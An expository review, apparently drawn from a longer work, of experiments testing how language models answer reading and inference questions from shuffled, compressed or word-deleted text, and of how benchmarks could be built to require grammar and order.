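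"Calendar" is a content word, so this error isn't about grammar. But function words, like the "not" in the boat passage, also matter to some questions and not to others. How much grammar affects a model's score therefore depends on how many questions require such words, and a test of a passage's main facts has few of those questions.

The losses on headline facts may be larger than reported. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and the wrong options, and Arbuzov and colleagues report no scores for answering without the passage, so some answers may have been easy to guess. The comparison with LLMLingua-2 also favours Telegraph English, because Telegraph English kept 58.5% of the tokens on average and LLMLingua-2 kept 50%. Telegraph English also retains some grammar, since it has symbols for "because", "not" and "therefore".

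Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, told models to compress text for another model, with no regard for human readers. The compressed text mixes several languages with emoji and mathematical symbols. Compression raised the text's perplexity for Llama-3-8B from 9.6 to 176.6, so it was very unlike ordinary writing. On 30 questions about ten long passages, university students did worse with the compressed version than with the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

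Zhu and colleagues report that models kept 99.5% of their original accuracy when the text was compressed to 27.9% of its length. But on 214 questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test with long passages, the loss in accuracy depended strongly on which model compressed the text. The figures in parentheses are the average number of reasoning tokens the model used before answering.

| Model answering | Original text | Compressed by GPT-5.4 | Compressed by Kimi |
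|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.9% (116) | 94.4% (138) | 76.6% (298) |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% (59) | 92.5% (65) | 70.6% (213) |
| Gemini | 97.2% (596) | 93.5% (711) | 77.1% (1,621) |
| DeepSeek | 94.4% (473) | 90.2% (773) | 69.6% (2,493) |

Claude was almost as accurate with GPT-5.4's compressed text as with the original, but used about a fifth more reasoning tokens. Similarly, people in the 1977 experiment spent longer on scrambled stories but summarized them about as well as intact ones. Claude may have used the extra tokens to decode the strange text or to search for details that the compression had removed.

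In both studies, a model with access to the intact passage selected what to keep. The high scores show that models can answer questions from text that lacks ordinary English grammar, but part of the comprehension happened during compression.

### Moving sentences and other parts of a prompt

Shuffling sentences did little harm to BERT's performance on SQuAD, and some newer models seem to benefit from it. In 2025, Chroma, a company that makes search software, tested 18 large language models on finding a fact in a long text. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*, the models did better when the text's sentences were in random order than in logical order. The reason is unclear. Finding one fact doesn't require following the surrounding text, so this result is not evidence that models can do without sentence order when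 the answer depends on it.

Order can also change a model's answers when it carries no meaning. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) used passages made of independent hints, so rearranging them left the meaning unchanged. Models generally had higher exact-match scores when the hints that best narrowed down the answer came first. In *The Order Effect* (2025), swapping the two sentences in a paraphrase-detection task lowered GPT-4o's F1 by 2.78%. A drop of two or three points after a sentence shuffle is therefore weak evidence that a model had been using the connections between a passage's sentences.

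Shuffling can raise one model's score and lower another's. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) shuffled witness statements that were relevant to one another. GPT-4o's score on a correlation measure rose by 8 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 16. In one example, GPT-4o reached the right answer only after the shuffle changed which statement came first.

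*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effects of reordering and rewording the premises of puzzles about who is in front of or behind whom. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. When the premises were also reworded, so that "in front of" could become "behind" with the names swapped to keep the meaning the same, accuracy fell by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

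That study also shows that average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. When the experimenters added irrelevant premises, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely moved.

Sentence order matters more for some tasks. *eTracer* (2026) describes a model trained to find statements that a document supports or contradicts. Shuffling the document's sentences lowered the model's F1 for contradictions by 21.1%, to about the level of a companion model that works on pairs of sentences. The shuffle therefore removed most of the benefit of reading the sentences in context. Part of the loss may be due to distribution shift, since the researchers didn't retrain the model on shuffled documents.

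Large language models, unlike BERT, are also sensitive to the order in which they are given the passage, question and answer options. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, varied this order for 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four tests, two of them parts of RACE, was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which is about what the models scored with no passage.

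These models lose points when the passage comes last because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The model therefore computes its vectors for the options before it processes the passage. The order made no difference for models like BERT, whose tokens draw on text from both sides. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 lost points.

Sentence shuffling could therefore affect the two kinds of model differently. If "She sailed to Moss" comes before the sentence that names Ines, BERT can still use the name when it computes the vector for "she". A GPT-style model can make that connection only at a later token, such as one in the question.

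### Shuffled reasoning text

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (May 2026) reports far greater tolerance of shuffling than has been found on SQuAD. Chen, Liao and colleagues had three models write out their reasoning on difficult problems, corrupted the reasoning and gave it back. They then made each model answer at once by starting its reply with words such as "Thus, the answer is". The table shows accuracy in percent.

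| Problems | Model | Intact | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | OLMo | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Maths | GPT-OSS | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Maths | DeepSeek | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Code | OLMo | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| Code | GPT-OSS | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| Code | DeepSeek | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
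| Science | OLMo | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 35.9 |
| Science | GPT-OSS | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Science | DeepSeek | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.0 |

Two of the models did about as well on maths with all the words shuffled. Shuffling tokens ruined the text because it broke up words and numbers, which often consist of several tokens.

In Chen and colleagues' table, shuffling lines lowered OLMo's score on code by 9.6 points and GPT-OSS's by 6.9, although they write that the loss is less than half a point in all three subjects. A model can copy a maths answer from anywhere in the text because it is a single number, but a program needs its steps in the right order.

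The main difference from a reading test is that the reasoning usually contains the answer, often many times. In one example, the answer, 70, appears seven times. When the researchers hid every occurrence of the answer, GPT-OSS's accuracy on maths fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered accuracy by only another 2 points, perhaps because the model could still redo a last step such as 21 + 49.

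The model had also worked through the same problem before the shuffle. By contrast, Wikipedia editors wrote the SQuAD paragraphs without knowing the questions, so a model still has to work out which part is relevant. The result shows that a model can extract a conclusion from jumbled notes, but gives little evidence about whether it could have reached that conclusion from a jumbled passage.

### Restoring the original text

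A model that answers correctly from scrambled text may have first reconstructed the original. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* tested how well GPT-2 can do this. The researchers gave GPT-2 a passage of ordered text and the next seven words in unknown order. In 83% of cases, GPT-2 assigned the original order the highest probability of the 5,040 possible orders. However, the text came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, so the model may have memorized some of it.

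A whole sentence has too many possible word orders to check each one, so the researchers start from a random order. They cut the sentence into pieces, rearrange the pieces and keep the new order if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability. They repeat this until they find no further improvement.

They used the procedure to repair scrambled sentences for a BERT model fine-tuned on ordinary text. On QNLI, BERT scored 90.7% on intact sentences, 74.8% on scrambled ones and 86.4% on repaired ones. On MNLI, the scores were 83.7%, 65.5% and 79.4%. The repair recovered about three-quarters of the loss on both tasks using only the scrambled words and GPT-2's knowledge of English, so most of the information was still in the words, even though BERT alone couldn't use it.

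A probable word order can still be wrong. A sentence in which "Mao Zedong's philosophical essay furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis" was restored with Marx and Lenin's essay furthering Mao's thesis. The new sentence is fluent, so a reader would have no reason to suspect it. Longer sentences are also harder to restore. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, overlap with the original word sequences fell from 77 out of 100 for sentences of 5 to 9 words to 31 for those of 40 to 49.

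Training a model specifically to undo a shuffle doesn't guarantee success either. *Language Re-generation* (2026) shows a model's attempts to reconstruct a 30-word sentence during training. Late in the training, the output was still garbled, with some words repeated and others missing.

Scrambled letters were easier for a strong model. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 scrambled sentences, such as one beginning "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" ("Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters"). GPT-4's corrections reduced the edit distance, the number of single-character changes separating the text from the original, by at least 95%. It could also answer most questions directly from the scrambled text. Other models of the time did much worse when the first and last letters of a word were also moved.

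Restoring the text is impressive because scrambling the letters breaks words into unfamiliar tokens. But the words were still in their original order, so GPT-4 could use the grammar of the sentence to identify them, which it couldn't do if the words were shuffled. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can restore text when asked, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question.

### What changes inside the model

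Wu and Khosla studied models' internal responses to scrambled text in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (October 2026). They used 16 language models, from encoders like BERT to recent Llama and Qwen models. For every pair of sentences in a set, they measured the distance between a model's vectors for the two sentences. They then computed the rank correlation between one model's distances and another's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models rank all the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike.

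The average correlation was 0.47 when both models read intact sentences and 0.44 when one of them read paraphrases instead. It fell to 0.22 when one read the same words in scrambled order, about the same as for shuffled lists of only the content words (0.21). Scrambling had hardly any effect in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle of the network.

The models' internal vectors therefore depend on more than which words are present. Yet models often give the same answer to a question after the text is shuffled, so corruption can change a model's vectors without changing its answer. Wu and Khosla didn't ask the models any questions, so their results don't show whether the change in the vectors affects the answers.

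Smaller changes of order had much less effect. The correlation hardly changed when one model was given two sentences in reverse order, or "The doctor advised the president" instead of "The president advised the doctor". The models may still represent the difference, because a distinction can be present in a vector without much affecting its distance from thousands of others. Papadimitriou and colleagues could identify subject and object roles from the vectors of BERT and GPT-2.

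Changing whether a sentence was negative had a far larger effect, lowering the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. In these pairs, "Nobody is riding the bicycle" might become "A person is riding the bicycle", so some of the words changed as well as the meaning. Wu and Khosla argue that the changed words can't fully explain the effect, because it was smallest in the first layer and grew with depth.

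## Shortcuts, memorized tests or prior knowledge

A large language model that answers correctly from damaged text may not have needed the missing words. The three common explanations for its success make different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the answer comes from | Items that should survive damage best | What should remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving cues | Remaining words that happen to predict the answer | Items with strong cues, even new ones | Deleting the cue words |
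| Memorized test | The item and its answer, seen in training | Items in the training data | Using items written after training |
| Prior knowledge | Facts the model already knows | Items about well-known facts, even with no passage | Asking about facts the model can't know |

The prediction about memorized items is uncertain, because a model that has learned an item's exact wording may not recognize it once the wording changes. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. This training raised scores by 18.7 points more on the original questions than on paraphrases. Deleting words and shuffling sentences might therefore lower scores more on memorized items than on new ones. If memory matters, though, the changes should still affect the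 two kinds of item differently.

Prior knowledge can override a passage. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three models whether one statement implied another, after replacing the first statement's verb phrase with a random one. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer yes if they had separately labeled the second statement true. The same reliance on prior knowledge would produce correct answers whenever the passage agrees with the facts, however damaged the passage is.

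### Inference as a kind of reading test

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested these explanations on eight large language models, mostly using natural language inference. In this task, the model labels a hypothesis as following from a premise (entailment), contradicting it or neither (neutral). Checking an answer to a reading question is similar. If the proposed answer to "Who got the boat?" is "a dentist", the passage should entail "A dentist got the boat."

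Unlike natural language inference, an extractive test has no hypothesis whose wording could reveal the answer, because the model has to find the answer in the passage. Multiple-choice tests such as RACE are closer to natural language inference, because the options can contain cues.

The study extends two earlier ones on fine-tuned encoders. In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues deleted every word of a given class, such as all nouns. Without nouns, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 69.8%, still well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing. For example, it correctly classified the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction. The researchers consider such sentences nearly unintelligible, so they attribute these successes to cues. But a person could also recognize this contradiction, because "not all"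 and "every single" remain.

They also tested RoBERTa on ANLI, a harder inference test with three rounds. Its annotators had to write hypotheses that a strong model would misclassify, which made easy cues less likely. Deleting the nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round from 73.8% to 43.7%.

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, applied the deletions to most of the GLUE tests. On the SQuAD-based QNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 71.0% without nouns and to 87.4% without verbs. Guessing gives 50%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing without nouns. In another test, RoBERTa correctly restored the first deleted noun in 34.1% of sentences when the rest was intact, but in only 14.7% when all the other nouns were deleted too.

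### Correcting for chance and for a favourite answer

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare systems by their retention above chance, using the same formula as for RACE. For RoBERTa on MNLI without nouns, retention is (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

Damaged text can also make a model favor a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of the pairs with nouns deleted. Favoring one answer lowers the score on MNLI, because its three labels are about equally common. BERT similarly abstained on shuffled SQuAD 2.0 passages, which raised its score.

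Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each answer's average score over the whole test before choosing the highest. Suppose a model's average log-probabilities on damaged pairs are −0.2 for neutral, −2.5 for entailment and −3.0 for contradiction. On one pair, the log-probabilities are −0.4, −1.5 and −2.9, so the uncorrected answer is neutral. Subtracting the averages gives −0.2, 1.0 and 0.1, so the corrected answer is entailment, whose score is furthest above its average.

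The correction raises DeepSeek's retention on MNLI without nouns from 22% to 49%, so the model had extracted more information from the damaged pairs than its answers showed. A user wouldn't see this improvement, though, because the correction requires the scores for the whole test.

### The gap between MNLI and ANLI

The table shows accuracy on intact text and retention after the nouns are deleted. ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. The retention figures for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok are not corrected for answer bias.

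| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, retention | ANLI, intact | ANLI, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
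| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly keep 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. RoBERTa has the same gap as the large language models even though it learned the task from MNLI's training examples, which suggests that the tests cause the gap.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had almost as high a retention on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral retained 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI, a ratio of about 1.6. They tested Grok on 400 items per task, so its MNLI retention could easily be off by ten points. One model is also too few to show that reasoning closes the gap between the two tasks.

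Cues may not explain the whole gap. Deleting nouns removes about 24 of them from an average premise in ANLI's first round but fewer than six from one in MNLI, so it does more damage to ANLI. ANLI also depends more on specific details. When only numbers are deleted, the four open models (the two OLMo models, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) keep 96–98% on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI.

Other deletions show which words matter. These are the ranges for the open models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

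| Corruption | MNLI, retention | ANLI, retention |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns deleted | 94–99% | 92–99% |
| Determiners deleted | 91–93% | 91–95% |
| Adjectives deleted | 77–82% | 64–75% |
| Verbs deleted | 64–79% | 49–64% |
| Nouns deleted | 47–70% | 14–29% |
| Only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept (open models) | 68–77% | 24–42% |
| All words shuffled within each text | 32–52% | 2–26% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 30–38% | 8–25% |
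| Premise removed | 17–39% | 15–37% |

Deleting determiners (such as "the") or pronouns lowers scores only slightly on either test. Keeping only nouns and verbs lowers them far more, and on MNLI the models then score not much higher than they do with no premise. This removes adjectives, adverbs and numbers as well as function words, so the drop isn't due to the loss of grammar alone.

Fine-tuned encoders can adapt to such damage. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7% when it also trained on text without nouns. OLMo 3 32B did not benefit in this way from five solved examples without nouns in its prompt, scoring 72% whether the examples were damaged or intact.

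### Looking for memorized items

MNLI is an old and widely copied test, so models might have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- **Guessing hidden words.** They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to supply it. When the word could not be copied from elsewhere in the item, Qwen recovered it in 29.0% of MNLI items and in 26.6–34.0% of items in the three ANLI rounds.
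- **Measuring surprise.** They checked how probable OLMo 3 32B found the least expected tokens in each item. By this measure, the first two ANLI rounds looked more familiar than MNLI.
- **Searching the training data.** They searched a public collection used to train an earlier OLMo version for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, against 21% of those in MNLI. Of the hypotheses with at least 13 words, they found only 1–4%.

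Models do worse on damaged text from ANLI than from MNLI, even though ANLI is more familiar to them. If familiarity made damaged text easier to handle, they should do better on ANLI. ANLI's familiarity probably comes from its premises, many of which are Wikipedia passages.

Within each test, they also compared the losses on items whose premise was in the training collection with the losses on the rest. They did this for the four open models on MNLI and the three ANLI rounds, under five corruptions, which gives 80 comparisons. The average difference was −0.8 points. Seven of the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, some above it and some below; about four would be expected to by chance alone.

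This is good evidence that familiarity with a premise doesn't help, but weaker evidence about memorized tests. A model that has read a Wikipedia sentence hasn't necessarily seen the hypothesis that an annotator later wrote for it, or the label. The search found too few hypotheses to compare them separately. The collection was also only a stand-in for the undisclosed training data of Qwen and Muse Glimmer.

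Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested for memorization without needing access to training data. They replaced all four options of a multiple-choice question with the correct one, so only a model that remembered the right letter could do better than chance. The four models they tested almost never did. Yet when the models saw the normal options without the question, in 11 of 12 cases they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter. In some cases, a model could work out the original question from the options, which is a kind of inference and not just a response to a telltale word.

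### Cues in the hypothesis

The cues in MNLI come from how people wrote it. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that negation words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" often marked the false ones. In a related dataset, a worker contradicted a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labelled about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

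Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a similar classifier and divided the test into easy items, which the classifier labelled correctly, and hard ones. If the cues remain in the damaged text, models should lose fewer points on easy items. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were deleted, 10.2 fewer when the words were shuffled and 18.1 fewer when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen showed the same pattern, though Qwen's difference without nouns was only 2.0 points.

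When only nouns and verbs were left, these three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on their easy items than on their hard ones. Scores on the easy items had started higher, by 6.2 points for OLMo 3 32B, so the gap narrowed but did not reverse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis interpret the larger drop as a reversal caused by the loss of negation words, but any corruption that brought both groups close to chance would have a similar effect.

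Adverbs provide better evidence for the role of negation, because the study's word-class system counts "not" and "never" as adverbs. They are the only word class whose deletion clearly does more harm on MNLI than on ANLI. Without adverbs, the open models' retention is 73–77% on MNLI and 82–84% on ANLI. Adding adverbs back to text with only nouns and verbs raises these models' retention by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but by at most 5 on ANLI. Adverbs other than negations could account for some of this difference.

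The hosted models, which run on their providers' servers, didn't show the expected difference between easy and hard items on MNLI. GPT-4o actually lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage for easy items only when the premise was removed, and Mistral and Grok showed none. These models' training data are unknown, so they may have memorized MNLI.

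Models may also use cues that a classifier can't detect if it sees only the hypothesis, such as whether the hypothesis uses more common words than the premise. "Sprint" implies "run", and the more specific word is usually rarer, so a model can often guess entailment when the hypothesis has the more common words. McKenna and colleagues found this tendency in all three of their models. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on inference data strengthens it.

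### Items that no model had seen

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items and had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. The remaining 52 items paired earlier and later versions of sentences from the articles.

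None of these items can have been in the models' training data, so the advantage of MNLI-style items should disappear if memory explained the results on MNLI. The table shows that the advantage remains, as it should if cues explained the results.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
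| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models keep more on MNLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs, the order reverses for all seven models tested. Negation can explain both results. Suppose the premise is "A dentist outbid a teacher for the boat." Here are two hypotheses that contradict it:

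| Version | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The dentist did not get the boat. | The teacher got the boat. |
| Nouns deleted | The did not get the. | The got the. |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | dentist did get boat | teacher got boat |

When the nouns are deleted, "not" still suggests a contradiction in the negated version, but the other version gives little evidence either way. When only nouns and verbs are left, the negated hypothesis seems to follow from the premise, while "teacher got boat" still contradicts the premise. Among the new items, 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contained a negation word, and none of the cue-free contradictions did.

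A perfect reader would also misjudge "dentist did get boat", because the deletion changed what the hypothesis means, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that the models take shortcuts. Their success without nouns is a stronger sign, especially on items that can be labelled from the hypothesis alone. Among MNLI-style items, the ones that can be labelled this way lost 11 to 28 points less than the others, a statistically reliable difference for seven of the eight models. The hosted models were among the seven, so they can use such cues even though they showed little sign of it on MNLI.

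The models also don't depend on cues when the text is intact, since they labelled 93–98% of the undamaged cue-free items correctly. They could evidently draw the inferences, but the MNLI-style items didn't require them to.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Fourteen volunteers, none of them native English speakers, checked the labels, and most items had only one annotator. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer. The MNLI-style items seem to contain stronger cues than MNLI itself, since the classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 54.3% of MNLI. Items written by language models may also have giveaways of their own, so some unnoticed cues may remain in the cue-free items. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that "There" at the start of a hypothesis signalled entailment in model-written data but not in human-written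 data.

### Answering from knowledge instead of evidence

BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering test, shows how a model can tolerate damage to a passage without relying on shortcut cues or memorized test items. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts write the questions and mark the sentences in research articles that answer them. One question is "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?" (CpG islands are stretches of DNA.) The experts must base their answers on the marked sentences and not on their own experience, but a model can use prior knowledge.

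Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged or removed the evidence for 1,519 yes-or-no questions and left the questions intact. Because damaged evidence made most of the models answer yes more often, they scored the models by AUC. AUC is the probability that a random question whose answer is yes gets a higher score for "yes" than a random question whose answer is no. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows how much of the models' above-chance AUC remained.

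| Model | BioASQ, no evidence | MNLI, no premise | BioASQ, only nouns and verbs | MNLI, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 27% | 92% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88% | 29% | 96% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 26% | 95% | 44% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 77% | 51% | 89% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64% | 41% | 83% | 43% |

The models keep 64–89% with no evidence, so they could have ignored the damaged sentences and still done well. Cues in the questions probably don't explain this. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on the three most recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer.

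Memorized questions are also unlikely to be the main reason models could still answer without evidence. On questions that ask for a name, models kept a similar share of their performance without evidence whether the questions were published before or after their training data ended. There were too few yes-or-no questions per year to run the same check. The models had probably learned the biomedical facts during training.

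Bondarenko and Viehweger (2024), in *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering*, found a similar pattern in four other models. The models answered 72–86% of BioASQ's yes-or-no questions correctly without evidence and about 95% with it. On questions they had to answer in their own words, they scored 35–44% without evidence and 61–65% with it. Prior knowledge alone therefore produces many more correct answers when a question has only two possible answers.

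The baseline for measuring how much of the evidence's contribution survives damage should be the score without evidence, like the score without the passage on RACE. Measured this way, the open models and DeepSeek keep 51–73% of the contribution when only nouns and verbs are left. GPT-4o keeps 23%, but the plausible range is wide (−14% to 50%) because the intact evidence raised its AUC by only five points.

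SQuAD needs the same baseline when the reader is a large language model, which might know to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes without reading the passage. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, found up to 40% of SQuAD's test entries in large collections of web text. They searched for the passages, not the questions, so a match doesn't show that a model has seen the test, but the model may already have read the relevant facts.

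## Building tests that require grammar and order

Test designers can't control what a language model already knows, such as who saw the Virgin Mary at Lourdes, but they can choose other passages and questions. Corruption experiments can guide that choice because they show how well a system can do without a given kind of information. When Sugawara and colleagues retrained BERT without function words, it still had an F1 of 85.4 on SQuAD 1.1, so a score of 85 on that test is no evidence that a system understands function words. A higher score is only weak evidence, because better word matching could also explain the extra points.

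In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, this is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a score supports the interpretation people give it. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, argue that machine reading tests should meet the same standard as tests for people. A high score on SQuAD is evidence that a system can answer questions like SQuAD's, but not that it can use grammar.

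### The case for leaving the questions alone

Someone choosing software to answer customers' questions mainly wants to know how often it will be right, and the best test of that is a random sample of the questions customers ask. If it is usually clear from the words alone who did what to whom, as Mahowald and colleagues found, many of those questions will require little grammar. Replacing them with questions that depend more on grammar would make the score a worse predictor of the software's accuracy with customers.

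Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, criticize most existing tests but accept this point for tests made from search queries. They call answering common queries a valuable application in its own right.

This defence doesn't fit SQuAD well, because its questions were written by paid workers rather than by people who wanted to know the answers. An average over ordinary questions also gives every error the same weight, though a mistake on a rare question that depends on the word "not" may be more serious than most.

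A question may also test something other than grammar. To answer "Did anyone bid for the boat in the second half of the year?", a reader has to know where August falls in the calendar, and scrambling the passage makes no difference. Sugawara and colleagues concede that a question can require complex reasoning, such as combining several facts, even if the reader only has to find the right sentence without working out its exact meaning. A corruption result therefore counts against a test only if the test is supposed to measure the skill that the corruption targets. A test of general language understanding should still include some questions that depend on grammar.

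### Controlling what makes a question solvable

Sugawara and colleagues propose two requirements for such a test. The first is that nobody should be able to answer a question without the skill it is meant to test. To check this, a designer can corrupt the passage and see who still gets the answer:

| | Model still answers correctly | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can still answer | The question is easy and doesn't require the skill | The model may be using a different method from people |
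| People can't answer | The model may be using a cue that people don't notice | The question may require the skill |

Only the questions in the bottom right are suitable, and even there a better model might find a way around the skill.

Their simplest proposal is to report each model's score on both intact and corrupted text, which requires no new questions. They also suggest removing questions that models can still answer when the text is corrupted, and using fictional passages so that a model can't answer with facts from its training data.

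Filtering has a mixed record. SWAG, a test in which a model picks the most likely next event, was filtered using classifiers repeatedly trained to recognize the right option by its style. When Sugawara and colleagues trained and tested BERT without the sentence that describes the situation, it still chose the right option 74.9% of the time, compared with 85.4% with the sentence. They suspect that BERT had an unfair advantage because a language model trained on the same collection of books had written the options. A filter removes only the cues that the filtering model can find, and a newer model may find others.

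A filter can also discard good questions. For *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that large language models couldn't answer from memory. They combined each extractive question and its answer into a yes-or-no question, such as "Was the author of *Hannibal and Scipio* educated at Exeter College?" They asked Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o this question without the document, and kept the item only if both models said no. This filter and a similar one for multiple-choice questions removed 33,827 of 37,023 items, or 91%.

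The 91% figure may overstate how many items the models could solve, because the right response was always yes. A model that answers yes to anything plausible would get every item removed, and two models guessing independently would remove 75% of the extractive items and 44% of multiple-choice items with four options. The process also left some faulty items in the test. In samples from the finished datasets, all three workers agreed that an item was valid only 81% of the time on average.

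Fictional passages keep a model from answering with facts it already knows, but not from answering with common sense. For example, a reader will expect the highest bidder in a boat auction to get the boat. Sugawara and colleagues (2021) point out that such a pattern can be knowledge in everyday life but misleading in a particular story. If the auctioneer ignores the highest bid, only someone who has read the passage will know who got the boat. The paper therefore suggests asking the same question about slightly different versions of a passage, as contrast sets do.

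### Deciding what a reader should understand

The second requirement is coverage. Even if every question depends on the skill it is meant to test, the questions may cover only a few skills. The 2021 paper organizes the skills with a psychological theory of reading, the construction–integration model, which has three levels:

- **Surface structure** is the words and grammar of each sentence.
- **The textbase** is the set of statements the text makes, with the links between neighbouring ones, such as what "she" refers to.
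- **The situation model** is the reader's overall picture of what is happening, which also draws on background knowledge.

In one of the paper's examples, a princess climbs out of a tower window while her mother is asleep, wanders a long way and goes into a forest. Answering "Who climbed out of the castle?" requires only the surface structure. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is meant to test the textbase, since the reader has to link "she" to the princess and recognize the climb as an escape. Answering "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires the situation model, because the passage doesn't describe that case.

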